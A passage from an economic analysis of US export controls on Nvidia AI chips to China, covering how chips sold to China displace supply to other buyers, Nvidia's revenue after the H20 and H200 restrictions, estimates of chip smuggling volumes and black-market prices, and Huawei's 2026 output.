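Allen could reply that extra Chinese demand would not have increased supply if chipmakers were already expanding as fast as they could. Wei says TSMC is building new plants as fast as possible, which supports this. But he also says TSMC bases its investment on its own, lower estimate of what customers will need. If caution limits TSMC's investment more than construction speed does, a reliable additional customer could lead it to build more.

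### How other buyers can lose more than China gains

If memory output cannot rise, each additional H200 leaves other buyers with 0.75 fewer B200s, because an H200 uses six memory stacks and a B200 uses eight. IFP calculates that other buyers lose 1.7 times as much computing power as the H200s provide, based on 8-bit arithmetic, in which a B200 performs about 4,500 trillion operations per second and an H200 about 1,979 trillion. The ratio is about 1.9 when measured by TPP, which also reflects the B200's speed in 4-bit arithmetic.

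The displacement rate is therefore 0.75 in chips but 1.7 in computing power, because a memory stack supports far more computing in a B200 than in an H200. If China bought one million newly made H200s, roughly the most that the January rule would allow, other buyers would lose 750,000 B200s. That is about 500,000 B300-equivalents, or 7 percent of IFP's forecast of planned production for 2026.

The ratio depends on which input is scarce. An H200 has one processor die, while a B200 has two of about the same size. If dies were the bottleneck and memory were plentiful, each H200 sold to China would reduce the supply to other buyers by only half a B200. The ratio also depends on how much weaker the chip sold to China is than the one it replaces. The table compares chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, except for the A800 and A100, which process data equally fast.

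| Chip made for China | Scarce input | Other buyers' loss per chip | Computing power lost for each unit China gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Any | 1 A100 | 1.0 |
| H200 | Processor dies | 0.5 B200 | 1.1 |
| H200 | Memory stacks | 0.75 B200 | 1.7 |
| H20 | Processor dies | 1 H100 | 6.7 |

The last row uses TechInsights' figure of 296 trillion operations per second for the H20. The ratio of 6.7 applies if Nvidia could have sold the same die as an H100. It would be lower if many H20s used dies with too many flaws to be sold as H100s.

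When output is fixed, limiting China to weak chips increases the computing power everyone else loses for each unit China gains. With the B30A, which is half a B300, others would have lost only about one unit for each unit China gained. But a limit on performance still reduces the computing power China gets from a given number of chips, so a million H20s would add much less than a million B30As.

### Is 1.7 too high?

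IFP describes its figures as maximum losses because they assume that memory output can't respond at all. If memory makers produced 41 percent of the memory for a Chinese order as extra output, other buyers would lose no more computing power than China gained. If American buyers bear three quarters of the loss, 22 percent would be enough to keep their loss from exceeding China's gain. In its summary, IFP makes the stronger claim that the American loss exceeds China's gain for "every H200 exported". That can't be true of H200s that Nvidia had already made and that nobody else wanted.

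The calculation also treats all memory stacks as equal. That works for the H200 and B200, which use the same type of stack. IFP uses the same method to estimate that each H200 exported to China displaces Amazon's Trainium3 chips with nearly twice its computing power. But Trainium3 stacks have 12 layers of DRAM, while the H200's have eight. If DRAM layers are the bottleneck, the loss is about a third smaller, or about 1.3 times the computing power China gains.

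Another objection is that some older production lines may not be convertible. As Nvidia makes fewer B200s and more Vera Rubins, fewer American chips will need the H200's type of memory, so suppliers will have to change their production before Americans can benefit from a blocked order. TSMC's conversions show that conversion isn't a serious obstacle for wafers. It is harder for memory, especially at Samsung, which makes its HBM4 layers with a different process. An H200 with Samsung memory might therefore take less supply from buyers of Vera Rubins than one with memory from SK Hynix or Micron. But Samsung might be able to use those lines for ordinary DRAM, which is also scarce.

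Outsourced packaging is a stronger objection now than when IFP published its calculation in March. If TSMC's packaging lines are what limits output, as Wei suggested in July, some dies and memory stacks may be waiting to be packaged. Amkor could turn some of these parts into additional chips by packaging H200s elsewhere. Wei said he would welcome Intel's rival packaging technology, EMIB-T, because it would similarly let customers use more of TSMC's wafers. But Amkor has a licence to use TSMC's CoWoS technology, so it might be able to package chips for American customers instead. In that case, Chinese and American customers would compete for Amkor's capacity as well as for other inputs.

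Lasting Chinese demand could also lead to new capacity, more plausibly for memory than for wafers. TSMC is moving tools away from the process used for the H200, so steady Chinese orders would be more likely to delay that move than to lead to a new plant. SK Hynix and Micron would risk less by expanding for China, because they could use the same DRAM lines for newer chips if either government stopped the sales.

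## Where blocked chips have gone: evidence from 2022 to 2026

If chip supply is inelastic, a seller's revenue should hold up when Washington blocks a sale to China, because other customers buy the chips, although the seller may have to cut its price to attract them. If supply is elastic, output and revenue should fall. When Washington allows sales again, output and revenue should rise if supply is elastic, while other customers should get fewer chips if it is inelastic.

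We can't tell from Nvidia's total revenue where the blocked chips went, because that revenue has grown throughout. Nvidia (2025) reported revenue of $44.1 billion for the quarter in which Washington stopped H20 sales, and by July 2026 its quarterly revenue had more than doubled.

| Quarter ending | Revenue ($ billion) | Rise on previous quarter | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44.1 | 12% | Washington stops H20 sales on 9 April |
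| July 2025 | 46.7 | 6% | No H20 sales |
| October 2025 | 57.0 | 22% | H20 legal again, but few sales |
| January 2026 | 68.1 | 20% | Washington allows H200 sales |
| April 2026 | 81.6 | 20% | Nvidia makes H200s, stops, then restarts |
| July 2026 | 96.2 | 18% | Small H200 deliveries |

Nvidia's growth slowed after the H20 ban and then picked up. This pattern could fit either elastic or inelastic supply, because Nvidia was also expanding Blackwell sales at the time and nobody knows what it would have earned without the ban. Nvidia's forecasts and what it did with particular chips and production lines are more informative.

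### The H20 after April 2025

The H20 ban had no grace period. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said on the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (May 2025) that the company had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the ban took effect and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next quarter.

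Few of the finished chips were sold elsewhere. Kress said the H20 had no market outside China, and Jensen Huang spoke of "inventory that cannot be sold or repurposed". In the following quarter, however, Nvidia sold about $650 million of H20s to a single customer outside China, which allowed it to reverse $180 million, or 4 percent, of the charge (Nvidia 2025). If $180 million was the full cost of those chips, Nvidia earned a margin of about 72 percent, close to its usual one, so it apparently did not have to cut the price sharply.

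Parts were easier to redirect. Nvidia said in April that it expected a $5.5 billion charge, according to Fortune (2025). Kress said the final charge was lower because Nvidia was able to reuse some materials, so parts worth perhaps $1 billion were available for other products within weeks.

Nvidia's forecast for the July quarter gives a rough idea of how much revenue it lost. It expected $45 billion after subtracting the $8 billion of H20 sales, which implies about $53 billion without the ban. It earned $46.7 billion. Even if the whole $1.7 billion above the forecast came from redirected chips and parts, that replaced only about a fifth of the lost sales. (The forecast may already have included some redirected parts, but Nvidia had also beaten its forecast the quarter before, when there was little time to redirect anything.)

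Nvidia's revenue fell by nearly as much as the blocked sales because hardly anyone else wanted the finished H20s, whose supply was completely fixed. Elastic supply would predict the same result, but the write-down is evidence about demand for one unusual chip, and we can learn very little from it about how many AI chips the industry can make.

Nvidia's revenue does not show whether the production capacity behind the H20 was redirected to Blackwells. Wafers take several months to process, so any capacity that the ban freed in April would have produced extra Blackwells in the autumn at the earliest. Nvidia's data centre revenue rose by 25 percent in the October quarter, after rising only 5 percent in the July quarter, but either redirection or the expansion Nvidia had already planned could explain that timing. Blackwells already made up nearly 70 percent of its data centre computing revenue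 in the April quarter, and Kress described the transition from Hopper as nearly complete.

H20 sales to China hardly resumed after the US government allowed them again in August. Fortune (2025) reported Nvidia's estimate that it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the October quarter if "geopolitical" issues were resolved, but it sold only about $50 million. According to VectorShift's summary of the November earnings call, sales were low because of geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition. Chinese regulators had also told companies by then not to buy the chip. Sales were too small to show whether other customers lose chips when China is allowed to buy.

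### The H200 from late 2025 to November 2026

The H200 should be a better test because Nvidia also sold it to customers outside China, but few of them were still buying it by late 2025. IFP cites estimates that Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s peaked at 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, then fell to 127,000 a year later and 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. The 700,000 H200s in stock were about thirty times that last quarter's sales. Nvidia may have held some back hoping to sell them to China, but most of the decline came before Trump announced that he would allow such sales.

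Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. That suggests strong demand, but buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need. These buyers also needed Beijing's approval to import any of the chips.

Huang said in January that Nvidia had "fired up our supply chain", and by early March it had about 250,000 new H200s. This quick response is not clear evidence of elastic supply, because wafers take so long to process that many of these chips must have been started before January. Nvidia may also have made them with memory and packaging it would otherwise have used for Blackwells, in which case total output may not have risen. Nvidia's revenue doesn't show whether this happened. Revenue for the April quarter was $81.6 billion, above a forecast of $78 billion that assumed no sales of AI chips to China, but it might have been higher still if Nvidia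 had made Blackwells instead of H200s that it couldn't yet deliver.

In early March, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and moved the capacity to Vera Rubins. This is the most direct evidence of inelastic supply in this sequence of events, because if Nvidia had been able to get as much capacity as it wanted, it could have increased Vera Rubin production without taking any from the H200. The stoppage alone is weak evidence, since Beijing had not approved the imports and Nvidia, having written off $4.5 billion of H20s the year before, had good reason not to build up more stock for China. Vera Rubin was also due later that year, so Nvidia might have moved some capacity in March anyway. There is no public figure for how many extra Vera Rubins it made as a result.

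About two weeks later, Huang said Nvidia was restarting H200 production because China had now given its approval. If capacity was as scarce as Nvidia's other statements suggested, restarting meant delaying other customers' chips. Nvidia may have thought a foothold in China was worth the delay, or it may have found capacity that was hard to use for newer chips.

Beijing's approval was very limited. Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, but that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing would not allow large-scale imports. At $27,000 each, those chips would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times the $2.4 billion of Hopper chips that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October, so Nvidia had probably not yet booked most of them as sales.

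Neither supply assumption allows for chips that nobody uses. At the same price, $2.4 billion would pay for about 89,000 H200s, and deliveries before August were small. The 700,000 H200s Nvidia already had could have covered all of these several times over, so it didn't need the 250,000 it made in early 2026. By IFP's memory calculation, the parts in those 250,000 chips could have gone into at most 187,500 B200s for other buyers. China did not gain any computing power those buyers lost. A displacement rate calculated per chip sold to China would not include this loss, because the chips had not been sold.

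On 17 November, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. There are several possible explanations:

- **Beijing's import limits.** With 600,000 chips already waiting in Hong Kong, there was little point in sending more.
- **New American rules.** Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Washington had issued new export rules the day before. But those rules left the H200 licensing policy in place, so they did not require Nvidia to stop.
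- **New leadership.** Huang had resigned the week before, and Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes its new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

A shortage of manufacturing capacity is a less likely reason. Nvidia's chips in Hong Kong were already finished, so leaving them there frees no memory or packaging for anyone else. Stopping production would free some, but Kress spoke only of shipments.

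What happens to those 600,000 chips will be better evidence because the H200, unlike the H20, is a full-strength chip that American companies have bought in large numbers. If Nvidia now sells the stock in the United States at close to the Chinese price, some American buyers probably wanted it all along. If it has to take another large write-down, that will support the view that selling old stock to China deprived Americans of very little.

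### Nvidia's assurances about American supply

Nvidia's most formal assurances about American supply are confidential. Nvidia presumably gave the supply certificate that the January 2026 rule requires, because the US government approved H200 sales. Whether the certificate was accurate depends on whether the chips came from stock or from new production.

For the stock, it was probably accurate, or nearly so. Nvidia also told investors in November 2025 that cloud companies were sold out and that its installed chips, including Hoppers, were "fully utilized", according to AllMind's *Q3 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. This need not contradict the earlier claim, because a company can keep every H200 it owns busy without wanting to buy another. The installed chips are already paid for and connected to power, while a new H200 takes space and electricity that a Blackwell would use better. VectorShift's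 summary of the same call lists power, financing, memory and foundry capacity among the constraints on the industry.

The chips in Hong Kong also suggest that American demand for H200s was weak, because Nvidia had months to offer them to other customers while it waited for Beijing. But Nvidia may have preferred to wait for Chinese buyers who would pay more, so the delay doesn't prove that no American company would have bought them at $27,000.

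The assurance is much harder to believe for new production. Nvidia's switch to Vera Rubins in March shows it had another use for at least some of the capacity. Other American companies were also short of chips. Microsoft said in January that demand for its cloud services exceeded supply, and Amazon expected almost all of its Trainium3 chips to be committed by mid-year.

IFP considers two ways Nvidia could have made the extra H200s. It could have used capacity it had already reserved and made fewer Blackwells and Vera Rubins. Every major American cloud company and AI lab uses those chips, but xAI would have been especially exposed because it relies almost entirely on Nvidia. Alternatively, Nvidia could have booked more capacity at TSMC and more memory. If both were scarce, this would have left less for other chip designers. If Broadcom had lost capacity, for example, Google might have waited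 longer for its own chips, and so might Anthropic and other companies that rent them.

In the second case, Nvidia could have breached the rule's capacity condition without knowing it. Evidence from Nvidia's order book can therefore show that an export harmed American buyers but can't rule out such harm.

### Suppliers hit by earlier export controls

The best statistical evidence on what happens to a seller after export controls comes mostly from before the AI chip shortage. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) examined American companies whose Chinese customers the Commerce Department had placed on its restricted lists. They collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes by hand, then used a commercial database to find their American suppliers.

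The study compares affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China, but not to anyone on the lists. Each comparison runs from three years before a listing to three years after it. The financial data cover 655 companies, 126 of them affected, between 2007 and 2022.

Affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent relative to the comparison group, and their workforce by 6.6 percent. Their operating profit fell by a quarter of its average. The suppliers also ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with Chinese customers who were not on any list. Yet they had no more American customers than before, and the shares of their customers in allied Asian countries and the European Union did not rise significantly. In a separate analysis of share prices, the average affected supplier lost 2.5 percent of its market value within 20 days of a listing,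 a total of about $130 billion across 156 companies.

These results look more like elastic supply. Sellers lost revenue, and there is no sign that they sold more to other buyers. Lower revenue isn't conclusive by itself, because a company with fixed output would also lose revenue if it had to cut prices to find other buyers. But these companies also employed fewer people, which makes it more likely that they were producing less.

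The study is a poor guide to AI chips in 2026. The suppliers it covers struggled to replace lost customers, whereas Nvidia had customers waiting. The study also measures the number of customers rather than how much each one buys, so its results would not show a supplier selling more to its existing American customers. Such sales would be the main effect for Nvidia, since the big cloud companies already buy from it. The study applies better to the H20, which Nvidia designed for China and struggled to sell anywhere else.

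Affected suppliers did not significantly reduce their investment in the three years after a listing, a result that may matter more for the long run. It is some evidence against Bloomfield and Gordon's argument that companies shut out of China will invest less and eventually produce less. The evidence is weak because most of these suppliers had lost particular customers rather than the whole Chinese market, and because the capacity that matters for Nvidia belongs to TSMC and the memory makers.

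CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, one of the study's co-authors, accepts that controls reduce American companies' sales and profits but argues that these companies' position relative to foreign competitors matters more. That may be right, but neither a supplier's lost profits nor its competitive position measures how many chips other buyers gain. Controls could cost Nvidia a lot of money and still give American AI companies more chips, or cost Nvidia almost nothing because Americans bought all the chips China couldn't.

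Bonnet and colleagues also looked for redirected trade in their European Commission working paper. The clearest shift they found was in chipmaking equipment, where exports to China from other producing countries rose by about 66 percent after the American controls. That increase means Chinese buyers found other sellers, but it doesn't show whether blocked American goods found other buyers. The paper found no significant change in American chip exports to Southeast Asia, and its data exclude sales within the United States.

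Their estimate for Taiwan is probably more relevant to Nvidia, because TSMC makes Nvidia's processors there. Taiwanese chip exports to China fell by about 26 percent relative to exports to other destinations. But the trade categories are just as broad here, and a comparison between destinations can't show whether the missing chips went to other countries or were never made.

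## Supply response and estimates of smuggling

Even if chipmakers can't increase production, smugglers may bring many more chips into China when Chinese buyers will pay more, because smuggled chips are only a small share of world output. The elasticity of smuggling is the percentage by which smuggled volume rises when the Chinese price rises by one percent and the world price stays the same. It depends mostly on how costly and risky it is to evade the export rules, and very little on how fast TSMC can build plants.

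### Smuggling can grow when output doesn't

Suppose chipmakers produce a fixed 100 chips and smugglers take four. Chinese buyers then offer more, and smugglers take eight. Other buyers' purchases fall from 96 chips to 92. If their demand has an elasticity of 1, the world price rises by only about 4 percent. Smuggled volume has doubled with no increase in output, and the displacement rate is 1.

More generally, in the two-buyer model, a one percent rise in the world price frees up chips equal to ε + ηu percent of all sales. Smugglers start with a share 1 − u of the market, so the chips available to them increase by

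(ε + ηu) / (1 − u) percent

When chip output is fixed, a price rise makes more chips available to smugglers because other buyers purchase fewer. If smugglers have 4 percent of the market and other buyers' price elasticity of demand (η) is 1, a 1 percent price rise increases the supply available to smugglers by 24 percent. The increase falls to 2.4 percent if other buyers hardly react to price (η of 0.1). With η of 1 and a Chinese market share of 45 percent, the increase in supply available to China would be 1.2 percent. If Nvidia instead fills orders in sequence at a fixed price, a disguised Chinese order takes a place in the queue, and later customers wait slightly longer.

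The smuggling channel usually limits the volume smuggled. Suppose Chinese demand has a price elasticity of 1 and doubles at every price. If the channel's supply elasticity is 4, smuggled volume rises by 74 percent and the Chinese price by 15 percent. If it is 0.25, volume rises by 15 percent and the price by 74 percent.

### How analysts estimate the volume

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a CNAS working paper, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Later work builds on this estimate, which comes from a Monte Carlo simulation that draws each uncertain input at random many times and records the spread of results.

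Most of the estimate comes from multiplying the number of vendors selling restricted chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Journalists had counted about 70 vendors and verified 25 of them, so Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. They gave a 75 percent chance that resellers like these were the only major channel, a 20 percent chance that a few cloud companies were also passing on part of much larger purchases, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

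Sales per vendor are the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist found that news reports implied an average of about 200 chips a year per vendor, or only 15,000 for 75 vendors. The model uses this average as the bottom of its range (17 a month, or 204 a year) because reporters had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. The midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale is about 1,565 chips a year per vendor, or roughly 118,000 in total. Grunewald and Fist therefore inferred most of their estimated 140,000 chips from a few large orders.

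As a check, they searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Some sellers' claims about their stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though some of the listings were probably fake and the largest deals rarely appear online. In October 2023, the same two analysts had put their median forecast for 2024 at 12,500 chips, assuming that smugglers made a concerted effort. Their central estimate rose elevenfold as more reporting came out.

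Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is one H100's worth of 8-bit computing.) The figure blends two calculations:

- **Chips leaving the legal supply chain.** Court cases and press investigations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts this for false or exaggerated allegations, then scales it up for undetected smuggling, which gives a median of about 530,000.
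- **Chips on sale in China.** This follows the CNAS method, with more recent chips and larger sales per vendor while Washington was blocking the H20 in 2025. The median is about 700,000.

The main uncertainty is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI's median estimate is 25 percent, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range is 10 to 80 percent (a footnote gives the upper end as 60 percent). The true volume would be ten times the detected volume at a detection rate of 10 percent and 1.25 times at 80 percent.

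The reported cases are uncertain too. Nearly nine tenths of their computing power comes from the allegations against employees of the server maker Supermicro and from chips reportedly missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Epoch AI allows that only half of the alleged Supermicro volume, and none of Megaspeed's missing chips, may have reached China, which would bring the reported total down to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI therefore seems a little too confident in saying that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000.

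ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also includes an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compiled the medians and 90 percent intervals (in brackets) shown in the table.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 |
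| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 |

The chip counts are fairly close, but this only weakly confirms them because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed its vendor numbers. Public records cover only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, while Grunewald and Fist think smugglers moved several billion dollars' worth in 2024 alone.

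Nvidia maintains that smuggling is "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is compatible with Epoch AI's median estimate, in which smuggled chips provide about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Neither the CNAS model nor Epoch AI's includes a supply elasticity. They don't need one for past years, because they estimate how many chips arrived, whether or not chipmakers produced extra ones. Only Epoch AI's model uses chip output, and only to divide its 2024 smuggling total into quarters, in proportion to H100 production one quarter earlier. This puts 18 percent of the year's smuggling in the first quarter and 33 percent in the last. For 2025, the model instead lets sales per vendor rise during the H20 ban, when Chinese buyers had more reason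 to use smugglers.

### From 140,000 chips to 4 percent of output

The Institute for Progress needed a figure for 2026, and got it from the CNAS estimate for 2024 in four steps:

1. It treated all 140,000 chips as H100s, which makes them 37,000 B300-equivalents.
2. It divided Nvidia's 2024 output of 554,000 B300-equivalents by the company's 60 percent share of TSMC's advanced packaging, to get 923,000 for all American designers.
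3. It divided 37,000 by 923,000, which is 4 percent.
4. It applied the 4 percent to its forecast of 6.89 million for 2026, which gives 276,000.

Treating every chip as an H100 overstates smuggled compute, because the CNAS model includes many older A100s. The model's estimate of 103,000 H100-equivalents is 2.9 percent of 2024 output, and the same share of 2026 output would be about 202,000 B300-equivalents. With that figure, the American compute advantage under elastic supply would be 14.0x instead of 11.7x.

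The last step matters more. IFP's output figures rise about 7.5-fold between 2024 and 2026, so keeping the share at 4 percent makes smuggling grow 7.5-fold as well. A constant number of chips gives very different results, which also depend on which chips they are:

| Assumption for 2026 | Smuggled B300-equivalents | Advantage if supply is elastic |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 H100s, as in 2024 | 37,000 | 25.3x |
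| 140,000 chips, all B300s | 140,000 | 16.8x |
| 4 percent of planned production | 276,000 | 11.7x |

Epoch AI's later estimates give IFP's assumption some support. Its median estimates of smuggled computing power equal about 4.5 percent of IFP's figure for production in 2024 and 3.4 percent in 2025. Smuggled computing power tripled while output quadrupled. The number of smuggled chips rose by only about two thirds, so much of the growth in computing power came from smugglers switching to Blackwells. But the interval for 2025 runs from 1.4 to 9.2 percent of output, which is too wide to show whether the share was stable.

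There is no strong reason to expect smuggling to scale with chip supply. More chips in circulation probably make it easier to hide a few, but smugglers respond to what Chinese buyers will pay and to the risk of getting caught, both of which changed a great deal in 2026.

### Chinese street prices

The price wedge was already large in June 2023, when vendors in Shenzhen told The Japan Times (2023) that they could supply A100s for $20,000 each, double the usual price. The evidence for 2024 conflicts. Grunewald and Fist wrote that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones in the United States, and GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* describes Chinese data centres renting out Nvidia chips for less than American ones did. But Epoch AI lists one deal in which chips worth about $50 million sold for $103 million, a wedge of 106 percent, and another in which $180 million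 of chips sold for $230 million, a wedge of 28 percent. Grunewald and Fist also estimated that three smuggling cases earned about $140 million in profit, which is hard to reconcile with a negligible wedge. Low rents are weaker evidence about the wedge, since they partly reflect chips already in China.

By mid-2025, B200 racks were selling in China for about 50 percent above American prices, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*. The best matched prices are for B300 servers, which contain eight chips. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, gives Chinese and American prices from industry sources at two dates. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* gives another pair, from the Financial Times in June. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia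 cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, and Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, give prices for November.

| Date | Price in China | American price | Price wedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $570,000) | $500,000 | 14% |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | 82% |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 | 175% |
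| 9 November 2026 | $2.8 million | $550,000 (April price) | about 410% |
| 26 November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | 400–500% |

These figures are rough. The June wedge would be 100 percent with Reuters' American price, and the last row uses the highest price on offer, which may be more than anyone paid. Downing's $2.8 million is for a "rack", which presumably means a server. The wedge also leaves out some disadvantages of a smuggled server, such as the lack of service and support from Nvidia.

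The Standard's sources attribute the price rise in early 2026 mainly to an American crackdown, after prosecutors charged a Supermicro co-founder in March, and to strong Chinese demand. Chinese AI models' share of the world's token use, a measure of how much text models process, rose from 5 percent to 32 percent in a year. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* adds that Chinese customs was holding up legally approved chips. Even servers with five-year-old A100s tripled in price, to as much as $82,000. If such a server has eight chips, at that price it costs nearly as much per unit of processing performance as a $1.1 million B300 server, which suggests that computing power of every kind was scarce in China.

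Scarcity outside China can also change the wedge, but whether it rises or falls depends on which world price the analyst uses. Suppose Nvidia charges $500,000 for a server and smuggling it costs another $300,000. The Chinese price is then $800,000, a wedge of 60 percent. If a shortage leads buyers elsewhere to pay $600,000 for immediate delivery while Nvidia leaves its price unchanged, the Chinese price rises to $900,000. The true wedge falls to 50 percent, because the smuggling cost is the same but the world price is higher. An analyst who compares the Chinese price with Nvidia's would instead calculate a wedge of 80 percent.

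Scarcity outside China explains little of the widening gap between Chinese and American prices in 2026. American prices rose by 10 percent between late 2025 and April, while Chinese prices rose by 75 percent. In November the two markets moved in opposite directions. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that, after the American rule on remote access took effect, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s that they had meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. In *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*, Stan (2026) found that rents were falling. Yet prices inside China apparently kept rising. Two and a half weeks of asking prices are weak evidence, and companies that had lost access to rented chips may have begun bidding for smuggled ones. But if scarcity outside China had been causing the gap,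 the gap should have narrowed.

The crackdown reduced how much smugglers would supply at any given price, so the price rises of 2026 can't be used to estimate the elasticity of the smuggling channel. The data for 2025 are slightly more informative. Smuggled computing power tripled that year by Epoch AI's median estimate, but the wedge on a B300 server was only 14 percent at the end of the year. If both figures are about right, the channel was quite elastic in 2025.

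Prices offer another way to guess the volume smuggled in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is about 126,000 B300-equivalents. If Chinese demand has an elasticity of 1 and did not grow, doubling the price would cut this to 63,000, and the American advantage would be about 22x. If demand tripled at every price, purchases at the doubled price would rise to 189,000, and the advantage would be 14.5x. At November's prices, purchases would be much lower. Smuggling would reach IFP's 276,000 at double the price only if demand had grown more than fourfold.

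### Comparing the errors

With 4 percent smuggled, IFP's model gives an American advantage of 11.7x if supply is elastic and 11.2x if it is inelastic. The next table keeps IFP's method but replaces the 4 percent with shares from the ends of the published intervals. Like IFP, it counts the chips in the CNAS estimate as H100s.

| Estimate applied to 2026 | Share of output | Elastic supply | Inelastic supply |
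|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, low end | 0.5% | 25.8x | 25.7x |
| Grunewald and Fist, high end | 22% | 3.1x | 2.4x |
| Epoch AI for 2025, low end | 1.4% | 19.8x | 19.6x |
| Epoch AI for 2025, median | 3.4% | 12.8x | 12.3x |
| Epoch AI for 2025, high end | 9.2% | 6.4x | 5.8x |

The advantage varies by a factor of three across Epoch AI's interval for smuggling volume and by a factor of eight across the CNAS range. Assuming elastic rather than inelastic supply changes it by 4 percent in IFP's scenario and by 22 percent at the top of the CNAS range. Uncertainty about China's own production also matters more than the supply assumption. IFP's sources put Huawei's 2026 output at between 62,000 and 160,000 B300-equivalents. With IFP's allowance for other Chinese designers and 4 percent smuggled, the advantage is 14.0x at the low end of that range and 10.0x at the high end.

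The gap between 11.7x and 11.2x may not measure supply elasticity. IFP's elastic scenario adds the smuggled chips to planned production. But chipmakers see a smuggler's order as an ordinary one, and IFP based its forecast on Nvidia's total output, which already includes chips that smugglers later take to China. If the 6.89 million includes the 276,000 smuggled chips, other buyers get 6.61 million and the advantage is 11.2x under either assumption. Elasticity would then affect the advantage only if Washington stopped the smuggling. In that case, the advantage would rise to 31x if other buyers got the chips, or to 29.7x if chipmakers never made them.

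## Whether restrictions reduce Chinese computing power

Smuggling reduces the number of chips that a restriction actually blocks. For the chips it does block, the case for restrictions rests on three premises:

- Chinese chipmakers do not replace them.
- Chinese companies do not replace them by renting computing power abroad.
- The manufacturing capacity they would have used goes into chips for the United States or its partners.

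Only the premise about manufacturing capacity depends directly on the supply elasticity of American-designed chips. If supply is fully elastic, that premise is false, but China still goes without the chips. China's total computing power falls unless it can make or rent enough to replace them. Any freed manufacturing capacity affects only the American lead.

The premises are partly linked. A blocked chip may go to a data centre in Malaysia that rents it to ByteDance, so the freed capacity still serves China. If output is fixed, blocking Chinese orders also lowers chip prices elsewhere and the rents that Chinese companies pay to use chips there.

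### What Chinese chipmakers can produce

A restriction makes computing power scarcer and more expensive in China. How much of the shortfall Chinese chipmakers make up depends on their own supply elasticity, which has little to do with TSMC's.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, had considered one million a reasonable guess and two million an aggressive one. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would have the processing performance of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia this year.

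That comes to about 232,000 B300-equivalents. Epoch AI attributes 80 percent of Chinese AI chip production to Huawei, so the national total would be about 290,000, which is still more than the 167,000 in IFP's scenarios. With 290,000, the American advantage without exports or smuggling would be about 18x instead of 31x.

Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, China's leading foundry, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000 of them. High-bandwidth memory is much scarcer, so Huawei has to spread its chips across several kinds of memory:

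| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |

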